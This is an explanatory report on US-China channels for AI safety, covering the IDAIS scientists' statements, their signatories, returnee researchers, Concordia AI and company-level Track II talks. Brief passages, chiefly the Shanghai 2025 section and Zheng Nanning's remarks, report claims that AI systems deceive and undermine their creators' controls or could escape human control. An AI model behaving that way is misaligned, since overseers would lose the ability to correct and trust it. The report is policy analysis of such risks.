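### Shanghai, 2025: systems that deceive

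In a July 2025 statement, the scientists wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and gave examples. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, pointed out that earlier texts had placed the risks largely in the future.

The meeting focused on misalignment and on deception that would hide it. The signatories asked governments to require safety evaluations, tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and monitoring before and after release. They again called for red lines, this time verifiable ones, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also called for research into systems that are safe by design, because a deceptive system could work around safeguards added to a finished model.

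### London, 2026: attacks by criminals and terrorists

The London meeting of April 2026 dealt with a different subject, the use of AI by people not acting for a government to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement in both languages. The signatories predicted that within a year such people, even those with minimal resources, would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. This prediction, which runs to April 2027, is the most testable claim in the five statements.

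The measures are also more concrete. Governments and developers would jointly set the level of cyberattack ability that triggers pre-release testing and a delayed release. They would write this into a "legal compact", because the signatories did not want to rely on voluntary promises alone. During the delay, vetted defenders would have early access to the model so they could repair the flaws it can find before attackers use it. Developers would check the identities of users of the most dangerous models.

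Much of the scientists' advice on biology concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers cannot recall these models, and users can remove their safeguards. The scientists therefore recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, though they admitted that this would slow the spread of dangerous abilities but not stop it. They also wanted mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and an oversight system, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, in which authorities would see the riskiest models early.

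The London signatories named the United States and China in particular as responsible for coordinating all this. They mentioned loss of control, the main subject nine months earlier, almost only as a later danger for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning. The statement contains no red lines, no mandatory registration of models and no new international body.

Events explain part of the change. The scientists met in the same month that Anthropic released Mythos, and they described systems able to find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The subject is also politically easier because, like the one the Brookings and Tsinghua authors chose that year, it is a danger to both governments. NTI, an American arms control organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association took a similar approach in a joint statement on biosecurity and AI, which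 likewise included deliberate misuse by non-state actors.

The English version of the London text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. A more important difference is in the footnote defining "non-state actors". The English version defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks foreign targets under a government contract could fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. Washington and Beijing have argued for years about who is behind particular attacks, so negotiators who borrowed this text would first have to agree on a definition.

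### What happened to the red lines

By their London meeting, two years after the one in Beijing, the scientists had reported AI systems coming close to several of the limits they set in Beijing. The limit on cyberattacks rules out a system that can carry out seriously harmful attacks on its own. In London, the scientists wrote that some frontier systems could execute offensive operations that had once taken specialists weeks. They also cited controlled studies in which AI gave people substantial help with planning virology experiments, compared with using the internet alone, which is close to the limit on weapons. At an earlier meeting in Shanghai, they had described systems that already undermined their makers' controls.

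In 2023 the same group wanted any system that crossed a red line to be shut down immediately. In 2026 it asked for testing, delay and restricted access. The newer measures are more practical, because a government can ask a company to hold back a model for some weeks far more easily than it can order every copy destroyed. But the scientists never explained whether the older demand still stood, and they left it out just when it might have started to apply.

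### Who signs

The four statements from 2023 to 2025 carry 107 signatures from 58 people. The table's national columns count people by where they worked and exclude the Safe AI Forum's staff and a few people with no listed employer. The table includes Zhang Ya-Qin among the Venice signatories, as FAR.AI does in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, although the list on the IDAIS website omits him.

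| Meeting | Signatories | Working in mainland China | Working in the United States | At companies that train leading models | Had signed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | 6 | 0 | – |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 32 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 17 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 21 |

Americans are a minority in every row. Bengio and Hinton, the best-known Western signatories, both work in Canada, and others came from Britain, elsewhere in Europe, and Singapore. IDAIS is therefore a channel between China and the West in general, and its link to the United States is weak. It has some contact with Congress through individual members. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua governance scholar who advises on AI policy, and the physicist Max Tegmark of MIT had both signed in Shanghai. On 30 April 2026 they spoke about existential risk at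 a meeting on Capitol Hill (Tsinghua I-AIIG, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who convened the meeting, does not belong to the governing party.

Seven people signed all four texts: the four founders, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two of the organisers, Heide and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. At the Shanghai meeting, about two thirds of the signatories had signed an earlier text. On the Chinese side, seven of the 25 people who signed at least once had posts at Tsinghua. One of them is Fu Ying, who also chaired CISS, the Chinese host of the Brookings dialogue. Someone involved in both channels can carry ideas between them, but the overlap also means that the two channels give less independent evidence of Chinese opinion than they seem to.

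Only five signatories worked at companies that train leading general-purpose models. Four were Chinese: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhu Yibo of StepFun. The fifth was Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek signed. Several other signatories worked at BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, research institutes that also train models. The shortage of company signatories is a serious gap because the series makes most of its demands of developers, and companies decide whether to test or delay their models.

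The Shanghai list also includes two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that helps write China's AI standards and evaluate its models. No American signatory held a comparable position. A Chinese signatory could bring an idea from the meeting to a standards committee as one of its members, while an American professor would first have to find an official willing to listen.

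### Texts with more signatories

Several other texts have gathered support from both countries, and they help to show what IDAIS gains by keeping its groups small. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The statement recommends no measures. The Center kept it short so that experts who disagreed on other questions could sign and learn how many others were worried.

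"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024, has 25 authors, including Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and another Chinese scholar, Gao Qiqi, who signed the Shanghai statement a year later. The authors argued that companies were investing far more in making AI capable than in making it safe, and repeated the demand that a third of research budgets go to safety. They also went further than IDAIS by calling on governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if necessary.

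The Singapore Consensus, which brought in companies, came out of a conference that Singapore's government held in April 2025 to agree on which AI safety research was most needed. The first version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), lists Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin among its lead authors. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). They included staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group and the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all in a personal capacity. Eight of the 14 members of its steering committee had signed an IDAIS statement. Another member, Chris Meserole, had helped to start the Brookings dialogue and now works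 at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

All these companies could take part because the document requires little of them. It describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and argues that sharing safety research puts each party at little or no competitive disadvantage. It calls, for example, for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, but it does not say that a company must delay a model that fails.

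A companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, comes closer to a norm for companies. It sets out ten principles, informed by leading developers' accounts of their own practices. One is to give an agent only the access it needs for its task, and another is to ensure that people can interrupt it. Engineers in Hangzhou and San Francisco can apply these without a treaty, and both have a commercial reason to, since customers hesitate to buy agents they cannot trust. According to the report, developers could have prevented many recent accidents with existing methods, so better methods will not be enough unless companies also have stronger incentives to use them.

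Two campaigns in late 2025 asked for much more. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits by the end of 2026. Its individual signatories include Tang Jie, listed this time as the founder of Z.ai, Zhipu's new name. In October the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. None of the IDAIS statements contains a general ban of that kind. The Beijing red lines would prohibit only particular abilities.

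These texts suggest a trade-off between strict demands on companies and support from people who work at them. People from the largest American and Chinese companies have put their names to a shared worry and to a list of research problems, but it is mostly professors who have backed texts that would make companies register models, pass audits or delay releases.

### What a signature costs and shows

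A signature on a joint statement is informative only if someone who disagreed would have refused to sign. The first Chinese signatures met that standard. Western scientists had been warning of catastrophic risk for years, but for most of the five years before 2024 outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists or officials shared the concern, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). When Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed in 2023, foreigners learned that two of the most respected figures in Chinese computing did share it, though a fourth signature from either of them adds much less information.

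Nearly all the Chinese signatories work at state universities, state institutes or companies that depend on official goodwill. They could lose a good deal by signing a text the authorities disliked, so their willingness to sign suggests that the authorities tolerate these ideas. Tsinghua even advertises the statements on its own websites. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, told the World AI Conference in 2025 that humans should always control AI. A professor who signs a warning about loss of control is therefore repeating something the premier has said, which makes signing safe but also makes the signature weak evidence of how strongly the professor believes the warning.

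Some demands would burden China, though. Chinese companies have released many of the leading open-weight models, and the London scientists wanted developers to test such models and sometimes delay them. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed that demand, which is better evidence of conviction than agreeing that humans should stay in charge.

American professors with permanent posts risk little by signing, and most of those on the lists had been saying the same things in public for years. Chinese readers can therefore learn little from their signatures about what the US government or American companies will do. They could learn more from an employee's signature, because the employer would bear the cost of the audits and delays, but Bowman signed as an individual and did not bind Anthropic. Zhang Peng, who was running Zhipu when he signed the call for developers to spend a third of their research budgets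 on safety, also signed as an individual and did not bind his company. The statement included no deadline for this spending and no request that anyone publish a figure.

### Objections and replies

Critics objected to the wording early on. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) questioned whether the Beijing lines were realistic and whether developers had already crossed some of them. Such doubts are hard to settle because the text forbids a system to increase its power "unduly" or help weapon designers "substantially", and two governments could each interpret those words in a way that clears their own companies. Later statements added thresholds and safety cases, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework with specific red lines and early warnings, against which researchers evaluated 18 models. But the London scientists still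 left governments and developers to set the thresholds. The five statements describe well how a red line would work, but there is no agreed way to measure when a model has reached one.

The small number of signatories is also a fair objection, especially since the organisers choose whom to invite. In China, however, a few well-placed people can achieve a lot. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe how some of the country's leading AI thinkers built China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. There are also signs of concern beyond the signatories. Zheng Nanning, a senior scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, signed none of the four statements from 2023 to 2025. But in July 2025 he warned the World AI Conference that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. Concordia AI noted that he had not spoken publicly about this before.

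Governments and companies can ignore a joint statement without consequence. The scientists cannot impose consequences themselves, so they have asked for measures that could, such as the auditors they proposed in Beijing and the legal compact they proposed in London. A statement may still be useful to an official who needs ready-made language, and one signed by both Chinese and Western scientists is harder to dismiss as the other side's propaganda. Zhang Ya-Qin has claimed that many governments, including China's, used the IDAIS statements as a "credible source of references" when they wrote their policies. He is a founder of the series and named no particular policy, so his claim warrants the same caution as Millionshchikov's report on the achievements of Pugwash.

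## Researchers who returned to China and the institutes they built

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the two Chinese scientists who helped found IDAIS, each worked for American institutions for many years before joining Tsinghua. Such careers could help safety norms spread between the two countries. Someone who has taught at Princeton or managed a Microsoft laboratory can still call former colleagues and co-authors, and knows which arguments persuade them. Experience abroad also brings prestige in China. Several returnees run institutes, where they influence teaching and hiring, and their students take what they learn to companies and other universities.

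But a returnee with all these advantages may have little interest in safety. Yao, Zhang and a third returnee, Song-Chun Zhu, have used similar positions in quite different ways.

### Andrew Yao

Yao left Shanghai for Taiwan as a child and went to Harvard in 1967 to study physics, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*. He earned a second doctorate, in computer science, in 1975. He then taught at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and at Princeton from 1986 to 2004, according to Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*. He won the Turing Award in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation and moved to Tsinghua in 2004.

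His influence in China comes largely through his students. Some founded companies such as Megvii, which makes AI software, and Pony.ai, which develops self-driving cars (TIME, 2024). Others teach at Stanford and Princeton, so his network now extends back to the United States. He has set up four AI institutes in China since 2018. In 2024, he became head of Tsinghua's new College of AI, and Xi Jinping publicly praised him.

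Yao has publicly warned about some of the AI dangers covered by the red lines he signed in Beijing, but he has also presented safety as an opportunity. In 2025 he argued that Shanghai could attract foreign experts and become one of the world's most important centres for governing AI safety, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. City officials have more reason to support a project that brings them prestige than one that only slows down their companies.

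He probably developed this concern after returning to China. When he left Princeton in 2004, he worked on algorithms and cryptography, and few American computer scientists worried about catastrophic AI. The reputation and acquaintances he gained during his decades in America made him an obvious partner for Western scientists who wanted to talk about AI risk in 2023.

### Zhang Ya-Qin

Zhang worked for Microsoft from 1998 to 2014, was president of Baidu until 2019 and has been at Tsinghua since 2020, according to the World Economic Forum's *Zhang Ya-Qin*. He learned how an American company works partly in China, where he ran Microsoft's Beijing research laboratory and chaired its Chinese business. He belongs to both the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

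In May 2023, before the first scientists' dialogue, he told the Chinese state broadcaster that nations should put safety above all technical and industrial advances, according to CGTN's *AI safety and responsibility above all else* (2023). That October he signed the Oxford statement, which called for a third of research budgets to go to safety. In March 2024, at the China Development Forum in Beijing, he suggested 10 percent, according to Yicai Global. Two months later he co-authored the article in *Science*, which again called for a third.

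The two figures may not refer to the same money, since the report from Beijing mentions developers' "funds" and the other texts mention research budgets. If they do refer to the same money, Zhang asked an audience in China for less than a third of what he had asked for alongside Western scientists. A person who carries a norm between two communities may well adjust it to suit each. That makes the norm easier to accept, but may leave the two sides with different versions of it.

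Zhang is also enthusiastic about AI. In an interview published in March 2026, he predicted that people might work only two days a week in about ten years without earning less, and that robots could outnumber humans, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The next month he signed the London statement on AI-enabled attacks. His institute is also interested in both AI development and safety. Its website carries its report on the Venice dialogue, Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), and news of a joint research centre on large models with ByteDance.

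### Song-Chun Zhu

Zhu left China in 1992 for a doctorate at Harvard and later led a large AI research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), according to The Guardian. He returned to China in 2020 and now heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and the AI institute at Peking University. At BIGAI, he leads a core team of scientists educated in China and the United States, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

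Song-Chun Zhu disagrees with the leading American companies about how to build general AI. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, an approach he calls "big data, small task". He wants "small data, big task", a system that can reason towards a goal from very little information, as people do. In January 2025 he argued that China should explore several routes at once, including models of human cognition, rather than simply follow the American one. CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu* summarises an interview in which he described the race to general AI as partly a struggle to control the narrative. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents similar doubts about the American approach among other senior Chinese scientists.

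This disagreement affects which safety norms a researcher will find convincing. Many measures in the IDAIS statements, such as thresholds and testing before release, were written with today's leading models in mind. If large language models will never become generally intelligent, there is less reason to fear losing control of them. There is still reason to guard against misuse, because a model can help a criminal break into a bank without being generally intelligent.

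According to BIGAI, a team Zhu led built a framework that lets a robot learn a person's values while they work on a task together. In BIGAI's sponsored article *AI gets a mind of its own*, he argued that Chinese thought about the mind is crucial to guiding general AI towards behaviour that benefits people. The article also mentions that his Harvard supervisor, the mathematician David Mumford, gave him a trophy for his persistence, so their relationship has lasted more than thirty years.

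Teaching a machine human values is close to what American researchers call alignment, but the phrase "human values" leaves open whose values are meant. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project in Wuhan, involving a Peking University consortium, in which AI systems learn from a real environment and start with values defined by the Communist Party. An American and a Chinese researcher could therefore both endorse "value alignment" while wanting quite different AI systems.

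Zhu has pressed the Chinese state to move faster on AI, whereas the Pugwash scientists used their knowledge of nuclear weapons to argue for restraint. According to CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, he compared the strategic importance of his institute's work to that of "two bombs, one satellite", the state programmes that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. In 2023 he joined China's top political advisory body, where he proposed treating AI with the urgency of a nuclear weapons programme.

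### Zeng Yi, who made his career in Beijing

Zeng Yi's career suggests that Chinese researchers don't need foreign experience to take up AI safety. He has spent it at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, trying to build AI that resembles the human brain closely enough to have a sense of morality, according to a profile by Henshall (2023). Around 2016 he became more worried about the risks and began spending more time with policymakers. In 2019 he directed the team that wrote the Beijing AI Principles, four years before the first IDAIS meeting.

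Yi Zeng is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and runs a laboratory for "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI that is more capable than people in line with human intentions. He also sits on China's national AI governance committee and has served on a United Nations advisory body, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. In April 2026 he joined Xue Lan and Max Tegmark on Senator Sanders's panel on Capitol Hill, where the speakers argued that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome rather than distant science fiction, according to Tsinghua University.

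Zeng's case shows that a Chinese scientist can come to worry about AI, gain authority at home and reach at least one American senator without a career abroad, though one case cannot show how often this happens. A foreign career may still help in other ways. Zeng's best-documented foreign contacts come through the United Nations and international conferences, while Yao has former students on American faculties and Zhang has former colleagues at Microsoft. Yao's and Zhang's ties may be more useful for finding out how a particular company tests its models.

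He also conveys Chinese views abroad, and told Henshall that he felt a duty to let the world know that Chinese scientists and policymakers have similar ideas. He cites a survey by his own centre in which 91 percent of Chinese respondents supported mandatory safety and ethics frameworks for AI models. If American officials believe that nobody in China cares about safety, they have less reason to accept limits themselves, so correcting that belief could matter as much as persuading anyone in Beijing.

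### Concordia AI

Yao and Zhang explain each side to the other as one task among many, while Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation whose reports and counts appear in earlier sections, does so full time.

Much of Concordia AI's work explains China to foreigners. Its English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers new policies, research and speeches. It also publishes a long report on the field, with a new edition released in the summer of 2026. The 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models over the previous half year, and identified 11 research groups behind a large part of them. The papers' subjects included making a model forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. American researchers could use the report to find people in China working on these problems.

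Concordia also brings foreign specialists to Chinese audiences. It hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the speakers in 2026 included Xue Lan, Yoshua Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. At the same conference, it launched the second version of a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and reported that several models had crossed a key threshold. Because the platform keeps testing models, it can give Chinese and American readers the same results to discuss.

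The drawback of Concordia AI's position as an intermediary is that it reports on Chinese safety work while also organising some of it and wanting it to grow. Its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. Foreigners who cannot read Chinese depend heavily on what it chooses to translate and how it defines a safety paper. Its figures are useful, but a count of papers measures researchers' interest in a subject and is weak evidence of what companies do before a release.

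### Who leaves, who stays and who returns

The supply of future returnees depends on how many Chinese researchers go abroad and how many of them come back. The best-known measure is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by the think tank MacroPolo, which covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo randomly sampled 186 papers from the 2022 conference and traced the education and employers of their 867 authors, using the country of each person's first degree as a stand-in for origin. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percent, and more for smaller groups within the sample.

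The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors from the 2025 conference. The table combines the results. Its last row is an estimate, explained below.

| Authors at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| Of these, share working in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| Of those with a graduate degree from abroad, share back in China | 12% | – | 28% |
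| Returnees as a share of those working in China | about 28% | – | about 18% |

Chinese researchers who study abroad are therefore more than twice as likely to have come back as they were in 2019, but far fewer leave. In 2019 about a third of the Chinese-origin authors worked in China. If everyone who finished their education in China also worked there, a return rate of 12 percent implies that roughly 24 percent of all Chinese-origin authors had trained at home and 9 percent had come back from abroad. The same calculation for 2025 gives 56 percent and 12 percent. The first figure is close to the three fifths who, according to The Economist, continued their studies in China.

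On this estimate, returnees fell from more than a quarter of top researchers working in China to less than a fifth. But their share of all authors at the conference rose from under 3 percent to about 6 percent, because China now produces so many more of the authors. China has more people who know both systems than it did in 2019, and they have many more colleagues who know only one.

Most Chinese researchers who had already settled in America have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced the 100 authors of Chinese origin in the 2019 sample who had been at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. This is consistent with the rising return rate, because the Carnegie researchers followed one established group, while The Economist took a new sample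 that includes recent graduates. The researchers who stayed also matter for this channel, since a Chinese-born professor at Berkeley can explain each country to the other without moving back.

A newer study by Carnegie China found that 40.6 percent of top AI researchers were in China in 2025, up from 27.1 percent three years earlier. The American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent over the same period, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The Economist's figures for 2025 are slightly lower, at 37 percent for China and 32 percent for the United States. Both sets of figures may overstate the shift, since American companies increasingly keep their best research secret and Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking University and Tsinghua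 lead the new ranking of institutions. Yao, Zhang and Zhu each hold a post at one of these universities, so they are well placed to influence young researchers.

The rise in returns extends beyond AI. The number of scientists in all fields moving back to China each year grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half came from the United States, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 2026). The study covered 1.2 million scholars and counted ethnically Chinese scientists as returnees if their affiliation moved from overseas to China, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*.

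For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite move, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Nearly all the researchers who have worked in both countries' laboratories are therefore Chinese, and few Americans know from experience how a Chinese laboratory handles a dangerous result.

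### DeepSeek and the home-trained generation

DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American companies in January 2025, is the usual example of a Chinese laboratory that did not need returnees. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up everyone named as an author on its first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions and 49 had been at an American one, 31 of them for just one year. An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 percent, had careers only in China.

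These figures probably understate how home-grown the company is. Zegart and Johnston's data list some DeepSeek authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. They also show Wenfeng Liang, the company's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied and built his businesses in China. The catalogue seems to have merged the records of people who share a name, which would credit some authors with foreign careers they never had. The Economist looked at degrees instead and found that none of R1's core contributors held one from outside China.

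Returnees are helping to build China's frontier AI, so Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates the role of talent that never left the country. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten returnees in the Carnegie study, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the world's best open models. Returnees are a weaker channel to laboratories like DeepSeek, which rely more on researchers who never left. An engineer in Hangzhou can learn from published papers how Americans test a model for dangerous abilities. But papers are less useful for persuading a manager to delay a profitable release, and they can't replace a trusted former colleague whom the engineer could call after an alarming test.

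Training in China does not by itself explain why a company stays away from the scientists' dialogues. DeepSeek was absent from the first four IDAIS statements, but so were OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and so was Moonshot, despite Yang's American doctorate. Younger researchers may be influenced more by a China-trained authority such as Zeng, a course at a Chinese university or a report from Concordia than by a returnee's experience at Princeton. The Economist reports that 47 percent of China's active AI researchers are still students, so what Chinese universities teach about safety will reach a large part of the field.

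### How much research the two countries do together

Joint papers are better evidence of a shared vocabulary than attending the same conference, because co-authors have to agree on what a problem is and what would count as solving it. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* examined 5,290 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and found that 141, roughly 3 percent, had authors from institutions in both countries. WIRED considers this a significant amount of collaboration for two rivals.

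That figure covers all AI research, and no comparable count seems to exist for safety alone. Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese safety papers a month in its 2024 report. If the share with American co-authors was twice the share for all AI research, there would have been roughly one joint paper a month. The true number could be higher, because safety researchers have a stronger reason to share their results, or lower, because some of the work concerns weapons and cyberattacks.

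Counting joint papers by institution also misses a good deal of contact between Chinese and American researchers. About 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China, and about as many have one from the United States. A paper that one of the Chinese graduates writes with an American colleague at the same institution counts as purely American work.

The clearest joint writing on safety consists of surveys and recommendations, such as the article in *Science* and the Singapore Consensus. The International AI Safety Report, whose February 2026 edition was led by Bengio (2026), has an advisory panel with members nominated by China and more than thirty other countries and organisations. The panel gave only technical feedback and does not endorse any policy. Such texts help the two sides describe risks in the same terms, but a joint experiment would show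 more, because both teams would have to agree on a test and accept its result.

### Skill, ambition and caution

Returnees may be far more likely to bring back technical skill and ambition than caution. Zegart and Johnston see the careers of DeepSeek's American-trained researchers as a one-way transfer of knowledge to China, and the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's Carnegie study fit that view. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at technology giants and five became professors at top universities. Sheehan and Zhuang do not mention any of them working on safety, though some may.

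China's Qiming Plan offers returning scientists salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Young researchers who had moved back told The Economist that they were drawn by a strong job market, interesting work and family. Engineers who know how to train a large model can use that skill as soon as they start a new job, but those who have learned to delay a release after a bad test can do so only if their employer accepts the delay.

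Yao and Zhang have both built institutes that advance AI and signed texts calling for measures that would slow it down. By the first IDAIS meeting, Yao had been back in China for nineteen years, and Zhang had left Microsoft nine years earlier. Their public work on catastrophic risk came after they returned, when they were senior enough to take up an unprofitable subject. Yang, by contrast, came back in 2023 with up-to-date knowledge of how to build large models and founded a company that depends on selling them.

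## Company executives and investors

Executives can turn a conversation into a change in practice most directly, and investors can influence executives. As head of Moonshot AI, Yang Zhilin can hold back a model that fails a safety test, which none of the professors in the scientists' dialogues can do. But executives and investors also have more to lose by talking, because their firms compete with the other side's companies.

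### The Geneva meetings of 2023

In July and October 2023, staff from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva to discuss the dangers of AI. Neither side announced the meetings. The Financial Times revealed them in January 2024, and other outlets' accounts are based on its report.

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on the Middle East, convened the talks. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, said he wanted to bring together "key US and Chinese actors working on AI" (Cohen, 2024, *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*). The meetings were kept secret from the public, but one negotiator said that the organisers had first briefed the White House and British and Chinese officials, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese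 companies*.

The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of the largest Chinese developers, did not take part, as The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* points out. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend, according to DailyAI.

The group could deliver less than one participant implied in telling the Financial Times that nobody could set international standards on AI safety "without agreement between this set of actors". The North American staff could take an idea back to the people who test and release models, but the Chinese experts could take it to officials, who might not put it to companies. The scientists' dialogues have the opposite problem, because nearly all of their few company signatories worked for Chinese developers. A norm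 about testing needs both North American and Chinese companies, and each channel has reached mainly one group.

The participants discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion, spending on safety research and possible technical cooperation. They also discussed policy proposals connected with the United Nations Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023 and Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. Drawing on the same report, Cohen writes that the talks affected the discussions around both events, while DailyAI says only that they may have fed into them and that little is known of the outcome. The Security Council met in the same month as the first Geneva session, so that session had little time to influence it. The October session could more plausibly have helped people prepare for the British summit, but no text from Geneva has been published to compare with the summit's declaration.

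The negotiators planned more meetings to discuss scientific and technical proposals for aligning AI systems with the legal codes and norms of each society. The two sides could easily agree to this because each would keep its own values. Such an agreement would not commit them to the same limits on what a model may do.

The White House did not disown the talks. Later in January 2024, Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, told the Financial Times that both countries wanted AI to be "safe and effective" and that this was a good area for collaboration. Today in the Markets carried the interview. The available evidence suggests that the Geneva talks reached the first of the five stages, contact, and perhaps part of the second.

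### Companies in later dialogues

Some Chinese executives did join a later channel, a Track II dialogue on AI. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), a body close to the Foreign Ministry, runs it with an American group led by Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. They held the second meeting by video in August 2024, according to CPIFA (2024).

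At the third meeting, in February 2025, the Chinese side included Liang Zhixiang, a senior vice president of Baidu, and Mei Tao, who founded and runs the AI company HiDream.ai. It also included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, two scholars who have taken part in other channels. CPIFA (2025) gives the topic as current risks in AI governance and how to address them. The only results it reports are that both sides thought the subject important and were willing to keep talking. It names the two American chairmen but describes the rest of their team only as a rotating set of leaders from government and private industry, so outsiders cannot tell whether any American AI developer took part.

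*Topics for Track IIs*, a guide by the American think tank IAPS, recommends that competitors discuss safety methods that do little to make a model more capable, such as ways to stop a system from seeking excessive influence or to detect when it is behaving dangerously. The guide also suggests sharing technical details of tests for abilities that would help a misaligned system escape oversight. A company that explained such a test would give a rival little commercial help, though it might reveal how far its own models had come. In a 2026 podcast from Tsinghua CISS, Fu Hongyu, who directs the AI governance centre at Alibaba's research institute, discussed how industry can bring first-hand experience to Track II.

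Chinese and American companies have also worked together on security standards for large language models. GZERO Media reported that Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta in this work in September 2024, through the World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva group founded in 2023 under a United Nations framework. The standards cover the supply chain, meaning the data, software and components that go into a model, and address problems such as data leaks and tampering.

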